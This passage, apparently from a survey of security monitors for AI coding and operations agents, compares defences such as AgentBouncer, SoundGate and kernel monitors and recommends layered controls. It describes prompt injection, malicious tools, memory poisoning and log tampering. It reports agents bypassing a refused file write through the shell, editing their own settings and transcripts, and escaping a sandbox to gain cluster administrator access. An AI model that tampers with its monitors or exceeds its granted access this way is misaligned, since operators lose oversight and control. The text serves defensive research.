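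The rules and stored decisions also make the arbiter practical to run. An average task without an attack required 28,167 decisions, because even a simple command makes many system calls. The profile settled 96.69% of them and stored decisions another 3.28%, which left the model 7.8 decisions per task, at about 3.3 seconds each. If the model had made every decision, an average task would have needed 25.5 hours of model time and cost about $13.

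AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79%) to a task that took about a minute without it, and $0.0036 (38%) in model costs. AgentSentinel made 63.7 model calls per task and added about 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost. A delay of 47 seconds is tolerable for an agent that works unattended on a bug, but it would annoy a developer waiting for each answer.

### Layer, timing and method

Joos and Pradel attribute much of AgentBouncer's advantage to its position at the system call. The results for each kind of attack help assess that explanation.

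| Share of attacks that succeeded | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0% | 20.00% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 0% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% |
| Drift | 34.12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% |

Malicious tools and poisoned repositories are the strongest reason to enforce rules at the lower layer. These attacks use the same tool calls as legitimate work, so any check that receives only tool calls must allow both or block both. This follows from the second condition for exact enforcement, and the experiment confirms it. Drift allowed nearly all harmless calls and stopped none of these attacks. AgentSpec stopped most poisoned-repository attacks, but only because one of its rules blocked every use of Python,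 which also prevented the agent from testing its work.

AgentSpec did better than AgentBouncer against prompt injection, where the harmful command is in the tool call itself. The other three delivery methods hide the harmful effect from the tool call, and the overall rate counts all four methods equally. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and nobody knows what mix a deployed agent will face. If prompt injections made up more than about 79% of the attacks, with the other three methods sharing the rest equally, AgentSpec would have the lower overall rate. It would still refuse about a quarter of harmless tool calls, and it had the advantage of rules written for the same collection of harmful code.

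AgentSentinel is the most useful comparison, because it also monitors operating system events and has a language model judge them. 115 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 36 against AgentBouncer. Part of the reason was timing, since in 24 cases AgentSentinel killed the process only after the full harm was done. Missing information seems to have mattered at least as much. AgentSentinel doesn't receive web addresses or the contents of requests, and it judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. It also has no event that records the killing of an unrelated process, and 16 of 20 attacks of this kind succeeded. Two monitors at roughly the same layer can therefore differ greatly in which actions they cover and how much information they receive.

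The defences also use different methods. LlamaGuard-Tool relies on a small safety classifier, AgentSpec on patterns and AgentBouncer on a general model with instructions written for coding agents. To isolate the effect of the layer, an experimenter would give one model the same instructions and context at both the tool call and the system call, and have it decide before the action takes effect. Joos and Pradel didn't run that comparison.

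They also built both AgentBouncer and the attack set. To compare it with competing systems, they had to rewrite AgentSpec's rules from Python into shell syntax and change Drift to work with an unrestricted shell, so the original developers might have got better results. They reduced the risk of bias by taking the harmful actions and bug-fixing tasks from existing collections and by including no rules against known attack targets in AgentBouncer's profile. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, 7.65% of attacks succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on one model, though it may still depend on the one agent they tested.

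### Who writes the context

All of these systems rely on context that somebody wrote, and an attacker may be able to influence the writer.

| System | Context | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight and AgentLoupe | Prompts and model replies | The user, the model and anyone whose text the agent reads |
| AgentKernel | Tool manifests and limits on the agent | The tool's developer, and the agent's developer and operator |
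| Tether | Labels and permitted hosts for each task | The operator |
| AgentBouncer | The task, the tool call and the agent's reason | The user and the model |

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the README task from the start of this section, telling the agent to first add a directory to the search path. The injected agent then appends to ~/.bashrc and gives the search path as its reason. The arbiter receives nearly the same task, reason and system call as for a legitimate request to change the search path. The attacker has used the context that was meant to distinguish the two writes to make them look alike again.

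AgentBouncer has two protections against this. The arbiter doesn't receive tool output, which is a common place for injected text, and it refuses clearly harmful requests whatever the stated reason. In one case, the task description presented a planted script as a required check. The script tried to overwrite cloud credentials, and the arbiter refused because a check had no need to do that. Manipulation is more of a danger when an access is harmless for some tasks and harmful for others, and those are the cases that need context.

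The experiment gives some sign of the danger. Attacks that included text in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for those that didn't. Joos and Pradel point out that most of the additional successes were actions without clear harm. But they only tested text written to persuade the agent, not the arbiter, so a determined attacker might do better.

Withholding the agent's stated reason from the arbiter would remove one route for manipulation, but the arbiter would also lose the best explanation for an unusual but legitimate action. The task description could still contain an attacker's text, because users paste bug reports into their requests and automated systems build requests from issues written by strangers. Labels set by an operator avoid this problem, as long as the operator doesn't derive them from the same text. These labels can be used to keep a secret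 file from leaving the machine, but they can't express whether the user wanted a particular change to the code.

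## Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach, and what that costs

An agent can get a harmful action past a monitor by misleading it. An agent with a shell may also be able to edit the monitor's rules, stop its process or change the records it relies on. How much the agent can tamper with the monitor in these ways depends mainly on where the monitor runs.

### Eight places for a monitor

The table's rows go from least to most separation. They apply to an agent that can run any shell command as an ordinary user but has no administrator rights.

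| Where the monitor is | What the agent could alter | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The model's response to the rule, and the rule itself if it is in a file the agent can write | The model |
| Hook in the agent's process | The process, and any settings and logs that the user account can write | The agent's software, its plug-ins and its configuration files |
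| Another process under the same user | The process, which it can stop, and any rules and logs that the account can write | Everything that runs under that account |
| Another user or container | Only what the operator shares, such as a directory or socket | The kernel, the container software and the permissions on shared files |
| Kernel | Nothing directly, but possibly the file that the rules come from | The whole kernel and the program that loads the rules |
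| User-space kernel or hypervisor | Nothing outside the sandbox, apart from what the operator shares with it | The sandbox software, the host and the sandbox's settings |
| Another machine | Nothing on that machine, unless a service there has a flaw | The machine, its administrators, its keys and the network rules that block other routes |
| Remote service | Whatever the agent's credentials permit | The service's owner and its permission system |

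An agent with administrator rights on the machine could stop another user's process, unload eBPF programs and change container settings. A monitor on the same machine would then be safe only if the agent's rights were confined to a gVisor sandbox or a virtual machine and the monitor ran outside it.

A monitor's parts can be in different places, and the agent may need to reach only one of them to get around it. Suppose the launcher that confines the test suite with Landlock reads its policy from a file in the repository. The kernel enforces the policy reliably, but the agent can edit the file before the next test run. Kodathala's separate gateway keeps the policy out of the agent's reach, but in the default mode, enforcement still depends on the agent's own software obeying the gateway's verdict.

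Joos and Pradel run the agent's tools in one container and keep AgentBouncer and the agent's own software outside it, so a malicious tool can't modify or switch off the monitor. They still have to trust the kernel, the installed system programs, the agent's software and the model provider. For a developer who runs everything in one local environment, they suggest rules that deny access to AgentBouncer itself. The monitor's safety would then depend on its own rules, and one missing rule could expose all the others.

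### Why a rule in the prompt is not a monitor

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work, such as managing files, processes and extensions, but run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority. The title overstates this a little, because ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel runs with full privileges, and the real kernel still limits what the user's processes can do. The researchers looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Only 11 had an equivalent that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate privilege levels and logs that the logged program can't change.

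They then judged common defences by Anderson's requirements that a monitor check every access, be tamper-proof and be verifiable. A rule in the system prompt fails all three:

- the model may not follow the rule;
- untrusted text reaches the model in the same input and can override the rule;
- nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with the rule.

Training a model to rank instructions by their source partly met the first requirement and failed the other two. Li and colleagues conclude that the monitor cannot be part of the prompt, however carefully someone words the rule. A prompt rule may still make the model attempt fewer forbidden actions, but it can't guarantee that a forbidden action fails.

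The audit rates hooks more favorably, as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. That rating is reasonable if the model can only request tool calls that the hook checks, but doubtful if the agent has an unrestricted shell, and the paper's experiments show why.

### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They focused on cases where the documentation didn't make clear whether code or only prompt text enforced a limit.

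Li and colleagues ran each test in a fresh container with no internet access, and a relay connected all three agents to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, which shows whether the software would block an action regardless of what the model decided. In live runs, the model chose the actions, and they repeated each test five times. To test model-based monitors, they had the script stand in for the agent while the model served as the monitor. They judged each result from the container's files and processes, because a tool's report of success or failure can be wrong.

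| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing a file outside the workspace | Only Gemini CLI's file tool refused in bypass mode, and the shell could write the file under all three agents |
| Changing the agent's own settings file | All three did so in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI also did so in a mode that permits edits |
| Changing the agent's own transcript | Claude Code and Codex CLI could do so in bypass mode |
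| Resuming from an altered transcript | All three accepted a forged record as a message from the user |
| Permissions of sub-agents | Same as the parent agent's in all 45 runs |
| Stopping a background task | Codex CLI stopped it, Claude Code reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for it |
| Failure of a model-based monitor | Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action every time |

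The experimental results matched what Li and colleagues had concluded from documentation and source code for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, and were more precise for seven. The verdicts on the other two changed from missing to present but poorly enforced, so both corrections were in the agents' favour. These results support the method, but the 25 mechanisms were not a random sample, and 84 of the 116 verdicts still rest on analysis alone.

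The file test shows that a gap can matter even without an attacker. In all five live runs, Gemini CLI's model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after its file tool had refused the write. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may therefore change a monitor's files if they block its progress.

Bypass mode accounts for many of the worst results, and it turns off important protections. In their other modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox and Claude Code requests approval. Li and colleagues also showed only that the agents could write to their settings files, not that they would adopt the changes. The tests used one model, specific product versions and no interactive interface. Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence about the true rate. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

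5 / (5 + z²) ≈ 0.57

so the behaviour might occur in little more than half of all runs.

Under all three agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process that belonged to the same user, including any API keys in them. If a monitor runs under the agent's account and keeps its signing key in an environment variable, the agent can therefore read that key.

### Interfaces that the agent can reach

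Even a monitor on another machine has to accept requests from the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base. Every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile process. For a gateway, these interfaces include the code that parses tool calls and any address that accepts approvals.

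The package service in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face failed this test in two ways. It made outside requests for the agents, and it had writable shared storage that agents in separate sandboxes used to communicate. The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The service existed to distribute software, but the sandbox's isolation depended on it, so it was part of the trusted base whether or not anyone had listed it. A general-purpose service has many functions that enforcement doesn't need, and the operator has to secure all of them. The paper recommends small, purpose-built monitors instead.

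SoundGate, the external gate for approvals and cancellations, is closer to that ideal. Khan sent it 180,000 malformed inputs of eight kinds, including forged approvals and incomplete messages. None caused it to release an action, and it kept running throughout. Each approval must carry a code computed from a secret that the agent doesn't have. Without this requirement, an agent that could connect to the gate could approve its own actions.

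Even a small monitor depends on a lot of other software. Khan lists the Rust compiler and standard library, the message parser, the operating system's network code, the file system and the cryptographic code. The formal proofs cover a model of the gate's core, and Khan relies on extensive testing to show that the real program behaves the same way. Kodathala's gateway depends on more software because it is a web application with a database and a separate store for rate limits and single-use numbers.

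A language model is especially hard to justify as part of a trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can specify precisely which actions a model-based monitor will allow, so nobody can prove that it meets a specification. The monitor's input also contains text that the agent controls. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Codex CLI's model-based reviewer received the agent's own justification, and its verdict went into a file that the agent could write to. They did not try to make either monitor approve a harmful action, so the tests don't show how easily an agent could exploit these weaknesses.

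### Protecting the log

A log is useful for an investigation only if the agent can't rewrite it. Rules that depend on the agent's history, such as the one that blocks outside email after the agent has read customer data, also need a reliable record. If the monitor gets that history from the agent's transcript, an agent that can edit the transcript can remove the entry that would have triggered the rule. The monitor should therefore keep its own record.

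Kodathala's gateway links its log entries with a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, its fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Changing one entry changes its fingerprint and breaks the link to the next entry. But someone who can rewrite the whole database can recompute every fingerprint. To detect that, the operator has to keep copying the latest fingerprint to storage that nobody can overwrite.

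The gateway also holds each user's signing key, so it could forge a user's messages. An operator who trusts the gateway can still rely on its log, but an outsider who doesn't trust it can't. Where this matters, Kodathala suggests using private keys that only the users hold, which requires more key management and makes checks slower.

Rules that depend on the time need protection too. The agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A rule against deploying software before a certain date should therefore use the monitor's clock, not a time the agent supplies.

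### Effort, context and privacy

The wrapper that connects a tool to SoundGate is 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and Khan did not have to change any framework's source code. Finding every tool that can cause an effect and keeping the list current is harder. A separate program can search the code for direct calls that skip the gate, but it misses calls constructed at run time and calls inside third-party libraries.

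A gateway on another machine adds administrative work. With Kodathala's design, the operator has to issue a key to each user and protect the gateway's master key. If several copies of the gateway run at once, they must share one store of single-use numbers, or one copy may accept a message that another has already accepted. Nothing visibly breaks if the operator forgets this, so the mistake could go unnoticed for months.

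A monitor outside the agent's process also tends to have less context, because it depends on other software to pass on the conversation. Kodathala's signed messages partly solve this by giving the gateway the user's own words in a form the agent can't alter. The gateway's policy doesn't use those words, but a monitor that judges actions against the task could. The user might still paste an attacker's text into a signed message.

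Adding context exposes more private data. The web requests that AgentBouncer decrypts for its arbiter may include source code or customer records. Joos and Pradel assume that the model provider neither misuses nor reveals this data. In their tests, the agent and the arbiter used the same model, so the provider already received much of the agent's work. An operator who chose a different provider for the arbiter would have to trust a second company with the data.

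Kodathala's gateway encrypts the messages, tool arguments and results it stores, but anyone who takes over the gateway can also get the master key. The operator can limit the damage by deleting old contents. The log's chain of fingerprints stays valid after the deletion because the fingerprints cover a digest of the contents, not the stored contents.

### When the monitor fails

If a monitor crashes or loses its connection, the software that depends on it must either block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). The choice matters for tampering as well as reliability, because an agent that can stop the monitor in a system that fails open can then do anything the monitor would have blocked. In a system that fails closed, the agent would only stop its own work.

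Khan tested SoundGate when it had never started and after killing it partway through a session. The wrapper refused the action each time, and no effect occurred. In the mode that keeps a permanent log, the gate saves each release to disk before replying, so after a restart it still refused to repeat an action it had already released. If the middle of that log is damaged, the gate won't start, because the log might be missing a cancellation or an earlier release. The operator then has to repair the log before any agent behind that gate can act.

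Li and colleagues tested the model-based monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, ranging from malformed replies to 100 seconds of silence. Both monitors blocked the action in every case, but only after one to three minutes of retries. By contrast, Landlock's sample code lets a program run without Landlock's restrictions if the kernel doesn't support them.

Failing closed is easier to accept if the monitor controls only consequential actions. With SoundGate, an agent can still look things up while the gate is down, as long as the lookups don't go through it. An action also stays on hold if its approver never answers. Khan handles this with a small program that rejects the action after a deadline. In a test with a half-second deadline, the gate also refused an approval that arrived too late.

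### Why the reported delays are not comparable

Published delays for three of these monitors differ by a factor of about 100,000.

| | aiAuthZ (Kodathala's gateway) | SoundGate | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported delay | At most 0.03 milliseconds | Median of 1.1 milliseconds | About 3.3 seconds |
| What it measures | One policy decision inside the gateway | Submission, automatic approval and release of one write | One model call about one access request |
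| Communication with the monitor | Not included | Local connection included | Connection to the model included |
| How often it occurs | Every tool call sent to the gateway | Every write | 7.8 times in an average task |

The aiAuthZ figure leaves out the time a request takes to travel to the gateway and back, which is the main drawback of putting the gateway on another machine. Kodathala ran the gateway on a separate virtual machine in one test but did not report the travel time. For comparison, the paper cites a median of 53 milliseconds for another system that looks up its policy in a cloud service. Kodathala also says each decision includes two encrypted database writes. Two writes to a physical disk would normally take longer than 0.03 milliseconds, so the figure probably doesn't include waiting for permanent storage.

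Khan's measurements give a better idea of how much delay separation adds, because they cover the same gate in two positions. A release took about 290 nanoseconds inside the calling process and about 53 microseconds when a Python program contacted the gate over a local connection. The second was roughly 180 times slower, partly because the Python program had to encode and decode the messages, but it still added only about 0.05 milliseconds. The 1.1 milliseconds in the table come from a customer-service benchmark in which each write also needed an approval, which software gave immediately but a person might take minutes to give. The benchmark's tasks lasted more than half a minute, so nobody would notice the gate's own delay.

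AgentBouncer's 3.3 seconds pay for a language model's judgement, which very few of its decisions need. The model calls take about 25 seconds per task in total. Spread over all 28,167 decisions in an average task, that is

25 s / 28,167 ≈ 0.9 ms per decision

By this measure, AgentBouncer is about as fast as SoundGate. But AgentBouncer adds 47 seconds to a task, and a developer waiting for the agent notices all of it. The model calls account for only about half of that time. The rest may come from intercepting thousands of system calls, or from differences between the runs with and without AgentBouncer.

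## Choosing layers for three kinds of agent

An operator seldom has to pick a single layer, because most agents cause several kinds of effect and each kind passes through different layers. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that defences differ in the operations they observe, the context available to them and the effects they can prevent.

The table below covers six kinds of effect and assumes that the tools run on the operator's machine, all outside traffic must go through a decrypting proxy, and only a broker holds credentials. Each cell shows whether the effect must pass through the layer, then how much of its meaning is visible there. "Fixed tools only" means that the effect must pass through the layer only if none of the agent's tools can run arbitrary code.

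| Effect | Tool call | System call | Network exit | Credential use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local file change | Fixed tools only; file and change | Yes; path, but not purpose | No | No |
| Process control, such as stopping a program | Fixed tools only; program and action | Yes; target, but not purpose | No | No |
| Web request without a credential | Fixed tools only; destination and content | Yes; address and port | Yes; whole request | No |
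| Authenticated change to a remote service | Fixed tools only; operation and target | Yes; address and port | Yes; whole request | Yes; whole request, or only a type of permission if the broker issues tokens |
| Message to a person | Fixed tools only; recipient and text | Yes; address and port | Yes; recipient and text | Yes, if it needs an account; as in the row above |
| Effect delayed until after the run | Only the preparation; rarely clear | Only the preparation; rarely clear | Only if the later program is behind the proxy; whole request | Only if the later program uses the broker; as above |

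Delayed effects are the hardest to assign to a layer. An agent may add a line to a shell start-up script, or change code that a continuous integration (CI) job will run the next day when it automatically builds and tests the project. During the agent's run, any layer can check only the file change, and Joos and Pradel acknowledge that AgentBouncer may not flag such a step as unsafe. The harm may come later from a different machine with its own credentials.

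Tools that run on a supplier's server also need separate treatment, because the operator's kernel and proxy handle only the request to that server. Whatever the tool does next passes through the supplier's layers.

To judge coverage, an operator has to know the paths that lead to each effect. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect. They drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, and nothing guarantees that it is complete. By their analysis, five paths skip every check above the kernel:

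- file and network operations by a tool's own code;
- requests to a local helper program;
- jobs handed to a scheduler;
- processes that outlive the tool call;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining layers above the kernel adds detail but not coverage. This is true of these five paths but not in general, since their table shows a network block stopping direct connections that the agent's permission checks miss. They also leave out credential checks, which a remote service makes regardless of the path a request took.

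### A procedure

The two conditions for exact enforcement suggest an order of work:

1. List the effects that matter.
2. For each effect, find the layers it must cross, given the tools, network access and credentials that the agent really has.
3. Put the rule at whichever of these layers shows the effect's meaning best.
4. Add a coarser rule at a lower layer, in case an effect takes a path that the first rule misses.
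5. Write down what remains uncovered.

The list should include reads as well as changes, because an agent has to read a secret before it can leak it. Surapani and colleagues count low-risk reads among the actions that need authorisation. The list should also mark irreversible effects. Steinder and Franke point out that no existing operating system abstraction separates reversible operations from irreversible ones, such as sending an email or deleting production records, so the operator has to mark them by hand.

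Sometimes no layer both catches every way an agent can cause an effect and shows enough about the action to judge it. The operator can then put the rule at the layer that shows more and remove the ways around it, for example by taking away the shell or a spare credential. Otherwise, the operator has to accept a coarse rule that also blocks useful work.

### An email and payments assistant

Suppose an assistant has four tools, which read email, send email, look up payees and make payments. It has no shell or browser, so every email and payment starts as a tool call that names the recipient and the text or amount. The main rules therefore belong in a gateway:

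- pay known payees up to a set amount;
- hold a first payment to a new payee until a person approves it;
- refuse email to outsiders once the assistant has read customer data.

Holding the first payment for approval avoids the outright refusal that lost useful work in Kodathala's banking test. Khan's tests showed that the hold works only if the approval comes directly before the payment on the same branch of work.

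The coarser rules belong at the credential and network layers. The bank can set a daily limit on the assistant's account, which holds even if the gateway approves a bad payment. The proxy can allow traffic only to the bank, the mail provider and the model provider.

A kernel rule adds little here, because payments of €10 and €10,000 both appear as an encrypted connection to the bank. It helps more if the tools work through local programs. On a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane, a kernel monitor by some of AgentSight's developers, prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. In these tests, an AI agent wrote the safety rules before each task began (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, *ActPlane*, 2026).

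The gateway doesn't cover the assistant's replies to its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which an attacker used a planted document or website to write instructions into the app's long-term memory. In later conversations, the app sent the user's data to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the data. An operator should therefore set a separate rule for changes to the assistant's memory and prevent the reply window from loading images from unlisted hosts.

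If the same assistant worked through a browser, its tool calls would be clicks and keystrokes, which reveal much less than "pay this person this amount". Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a browser-agent sandbox that checks web requests instead, because any change to a website's data must reach its server as a request. The main rule would then move from the gateway to the proxy.

### A coding agent with a shell

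If an agent has a shell, rules enforced on tool calls can no longer cover most of its local effects. The operator has to enforce rules about local effects on system calls instead. Layers where the agent's actions are easier to interpret are available only when the agent needs a network connection or a credential.

| Effect | Main rule | Coarser rule | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change outside the repository | The kernel refuses writes outside the repository and a temporary directory | The sandbox contains no other user files | Damage inside the repository |
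| Stopping an unrelated program | The kernel refuses signals to processes outside the agent's group | The sandbox has its own list of processes | Damage to the agent's own test servers |
| Upload of code or secrets | The proxy allows only listed hosts, methods and paths | The tests run in a separate sandbox that can reach only the package registry | Data inside permitted requests |
| Pull request | The broker offers one fixed operation | The code host protects the main branch | Harmful code in a valid pull request |
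| Code that runs later in CI | A person reviews the change before CI gives it any secrets | The CI job has its own proxy and no deployment credentials | Harm that the reviewer misses |

Many of the rules that developers write for coding agents concern something other than access. Zheng, Wu and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular projects:

| What someone would have to check | Share of rules |
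|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or output style | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% |
| The order of events or the movement of data | 16% |

AI models labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Rules about file contents, such as a preferred way to declare variables, are the largest group. A monitor that receives only a file path can't enforce these rules, so it's often best to check the finished change before anyone merges it.

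A rule about the order of events, such as "Run the tests before committing", is easy to check if each commit is a separate tool call, but a script can also make a commit. ActPlane can block the Git commit command in the kernel unless the test command has succeeded. The agent may write this rule itself, because it knows which command runs the project's tests, but it can't weaken rules that the operator loaded before it started.

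ActPlane matches the command by name, so the rule doesn't cover a different program that makes commits. If the operator mainly cares about what enters the shared code base, the code host is a better place for the rule, because it can refuse to merge any change that hasn't passed the tests, whichever program made the commit.

### A cloud-operations agent

An agent that repairs cloud systems may also have a shell, but most of its important effects happen at the cloud provider and require a credential. Whether the agent uses a command-line program, a script or a dedicated tool, it has to send the provider an authenticated request. The main rules therefore belong in a broker that reads each request and holds the only credential the provider accepts for such changes. Kernel rules still help protect the agent's machine, but they can't distinguish restarting a server from deleting it.

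The broker's rules should depend on whether someone can undo the operation. The broker might allow a restart, compare a firewall change with an approved request, and refuse to delete a database unless a person has approved it and a recent backup exists. If the provider's permissions can't restrict something, such as the port number, a proxy has to enforce the limit, as in He and Yu's design.

Permissions should also end when the task that required them ends. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which gives an agent time-limited tokens for each subtask and revokes them when the subtask ends. An agent that needed write access to repair a firewall would then lose that access before starting on an unrelated fault.

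Delayed effects can be especially serious in this setting. If the agent creates a scheduled job or a new service account, it may later make changes under its own permissions without going through the broker. The operator should therefore treat creating accounts, permissions and schedules as high-risk, even though nothing else changes at the time.

The broker still can't prevent misuse of a permitted operation, as when Azure SRE Agent released a virtual machine without finishing its five safety checks. The operator can make the broker require a record of all five, but someone has to ensure that the record is true and that these are the right checks.

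### How much two layers miss together

Suppose one layer misses a share a of attacks and another misses a share b, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The share m that gets through can't be larger than either a or b. The layers catch shares 1 − a and 1 − b, so together they catch at most 2 − a − b, which leaves at least a + b − 1. Therefore

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ m ≤ min(a, b)

The product ab is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other.

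In the AgentBouncer experiment, AgentSpec's rules on tool calls missed 28.82% of attacks, and AgentBouncer's checks on system calls missed 10.59%. Together they would have missed between 0% and 10.59%, or 3.1% if their misses were independent. The separate results for the four delivery methods, with 85 attacks each, narrow the range:

| Delivery method | Missed by AgentSpec | Missed by AgentBouncer | Most that both could miss |
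|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Malicious tool | 76 | 6 | 6 |
| Poisoned environment | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Poisoned repository | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 98 | 36 | 17 |

At most 17 of the 340 attacks, or 5%, could have escaped both AgentBouncer and AgentSpec. This is less than half the number AgentBouncer missed alone, because AgentSpec did better on prompt injections and poisoned environments. But nobody has run the two together, and the combination would still often refuse harmless calls, as AgentSpec does.

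*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint misses directly, though all the checks were at the tool call. The test had 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check used 174 text patterns, and the others were language models.

| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Expected together if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
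| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models in the table came from one vendor, but pairing models from different vendors helped little. Text patterns and a language model made a better pair because they mostly missed different actions. The sample was too small for Yang to establish that their misses were independent. The patterns weren't written for cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about those systems.

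Adding patterns for cloud systems reduced the patterns' miss rate by about a fifth, but the new patterns caught no attacks that a group of three language models had missed. An operator should therefore judge a new check by the attacks it catches that existing checks miss.

Using different methods for two checks doesn't help if both lack the same information. Any two checks at the tool call have this problem when the agent runs the planted test, so pairing one of them with a check at the system call would help more.

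Yang's attacks didn't adapt to the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised separately against a model and its guard, then got past both at once. The share of such attacks that gets through could be close to the upper limit, min(a, b).

Joint misses also become harder to measure as the layers improve. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one guard model stopped 96% of attacks, which left too few misses to show whether other defences missed the same attacks. Rashidi adds that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on a shared benchmark, so an operator may not find values of a and b measured on the same attacks.

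### How often harmless work fails

Each extra layer can also stop harmless work. With AgentBouncer, 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed because of the monitor. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a run of 40 calls is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)⁴⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be from 0.25%, if they all fall in the same runs, to 10%, if no run has more than one. Adding a second layer with the same failure rate would raise the estimate that assumes independence to about 18%.

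The same calculation with AgentBouncer's 3.42% rate of mistaken refusals gives at least one mistaken refusal in about 75% of runs. Most of those refusals cause no failure, so an operator who counts them would greatly overestimate how often the monitor interrupts work.

### Testing coverage

To test coverage, an operator can trigger a harmless instance of each effect and compare the monitor's record with what actually changed.

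| Effect | Harmless test | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Local file change | Create and delete a file with a unique name | An independent log of file operations |
| Process control | Start a dummy program and stop it | The list of processes |
| Web request | Send a unique code to the operator's own server | The server's log |
| Authenticated remote change | Add a label in a test account | The service's audit log |
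| Message to a person | Send an email to a test mailbox | The mailbox |
| Delayed effect | Schedule a job that writes a marker file in an hour | The file system, after the run |

The operator should repeat each test along every path available to the agent, such as a built-in tool, a shell command, a script and a tool server. If the effect happened but the monitor recorded no decision, the monitor doesn't cover that path. If the effect didn't happen and the monitor recorded no decision, something else may have blocked it, or the test may have failed. Even if the monitor recorded a decision in every test, the result applies only to the paths tested.

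Guardscope automates much of this. It first sends an action that the policy must refuse, then waits for the refusal to appear in the monitor's record before starting the test. Otherwise, a monitor that was still starting up would look like one with poor coverage. The tool then replays 15 fixed actions through real agent software without a language model, so every run is the same. A separate eBPF sensor records what happened in the kernel, and guardscope checks the monitor's record against the sensor's. If the monitor reports a refusal, guardscope also checks that the kernel has no trace of the effect.

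Toyoda and colleagues ran these 15 actions against several arrangements. The agent's own permission checks combined with a gateway covered all seven calls to tool servers, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but missed one UDP message and all seven tool-server calls. Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

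The ActPlane result also shows why an operator can't rely on a layer's theoretical coverage. The researchers' analysis found that a kernel monitor could check 13 of the 15 paths, including tool-server calls, in any deployment, but ActPlane lacked some of the necessary hooks. The test actions used only four paths, so the rest of the analysis is untested.

To test whether the monitor makes good decisions, which a coverage test doesn't measure, the operator should run realistic attacks and again check what changed. Joos and Pradel counted an attack as successful if, for example, a file had changed or a request had reached their test server. They found 37 attacks that AgentSentinel stopped only after they had partly taken effect, such as by sending the attacker a truncated request.

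The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the tools, configuration or kernel. Toyoda and colleagues could run ActPlane on only one of the three kernel versions they tried, because its eBPF programs failed to load on the other two.
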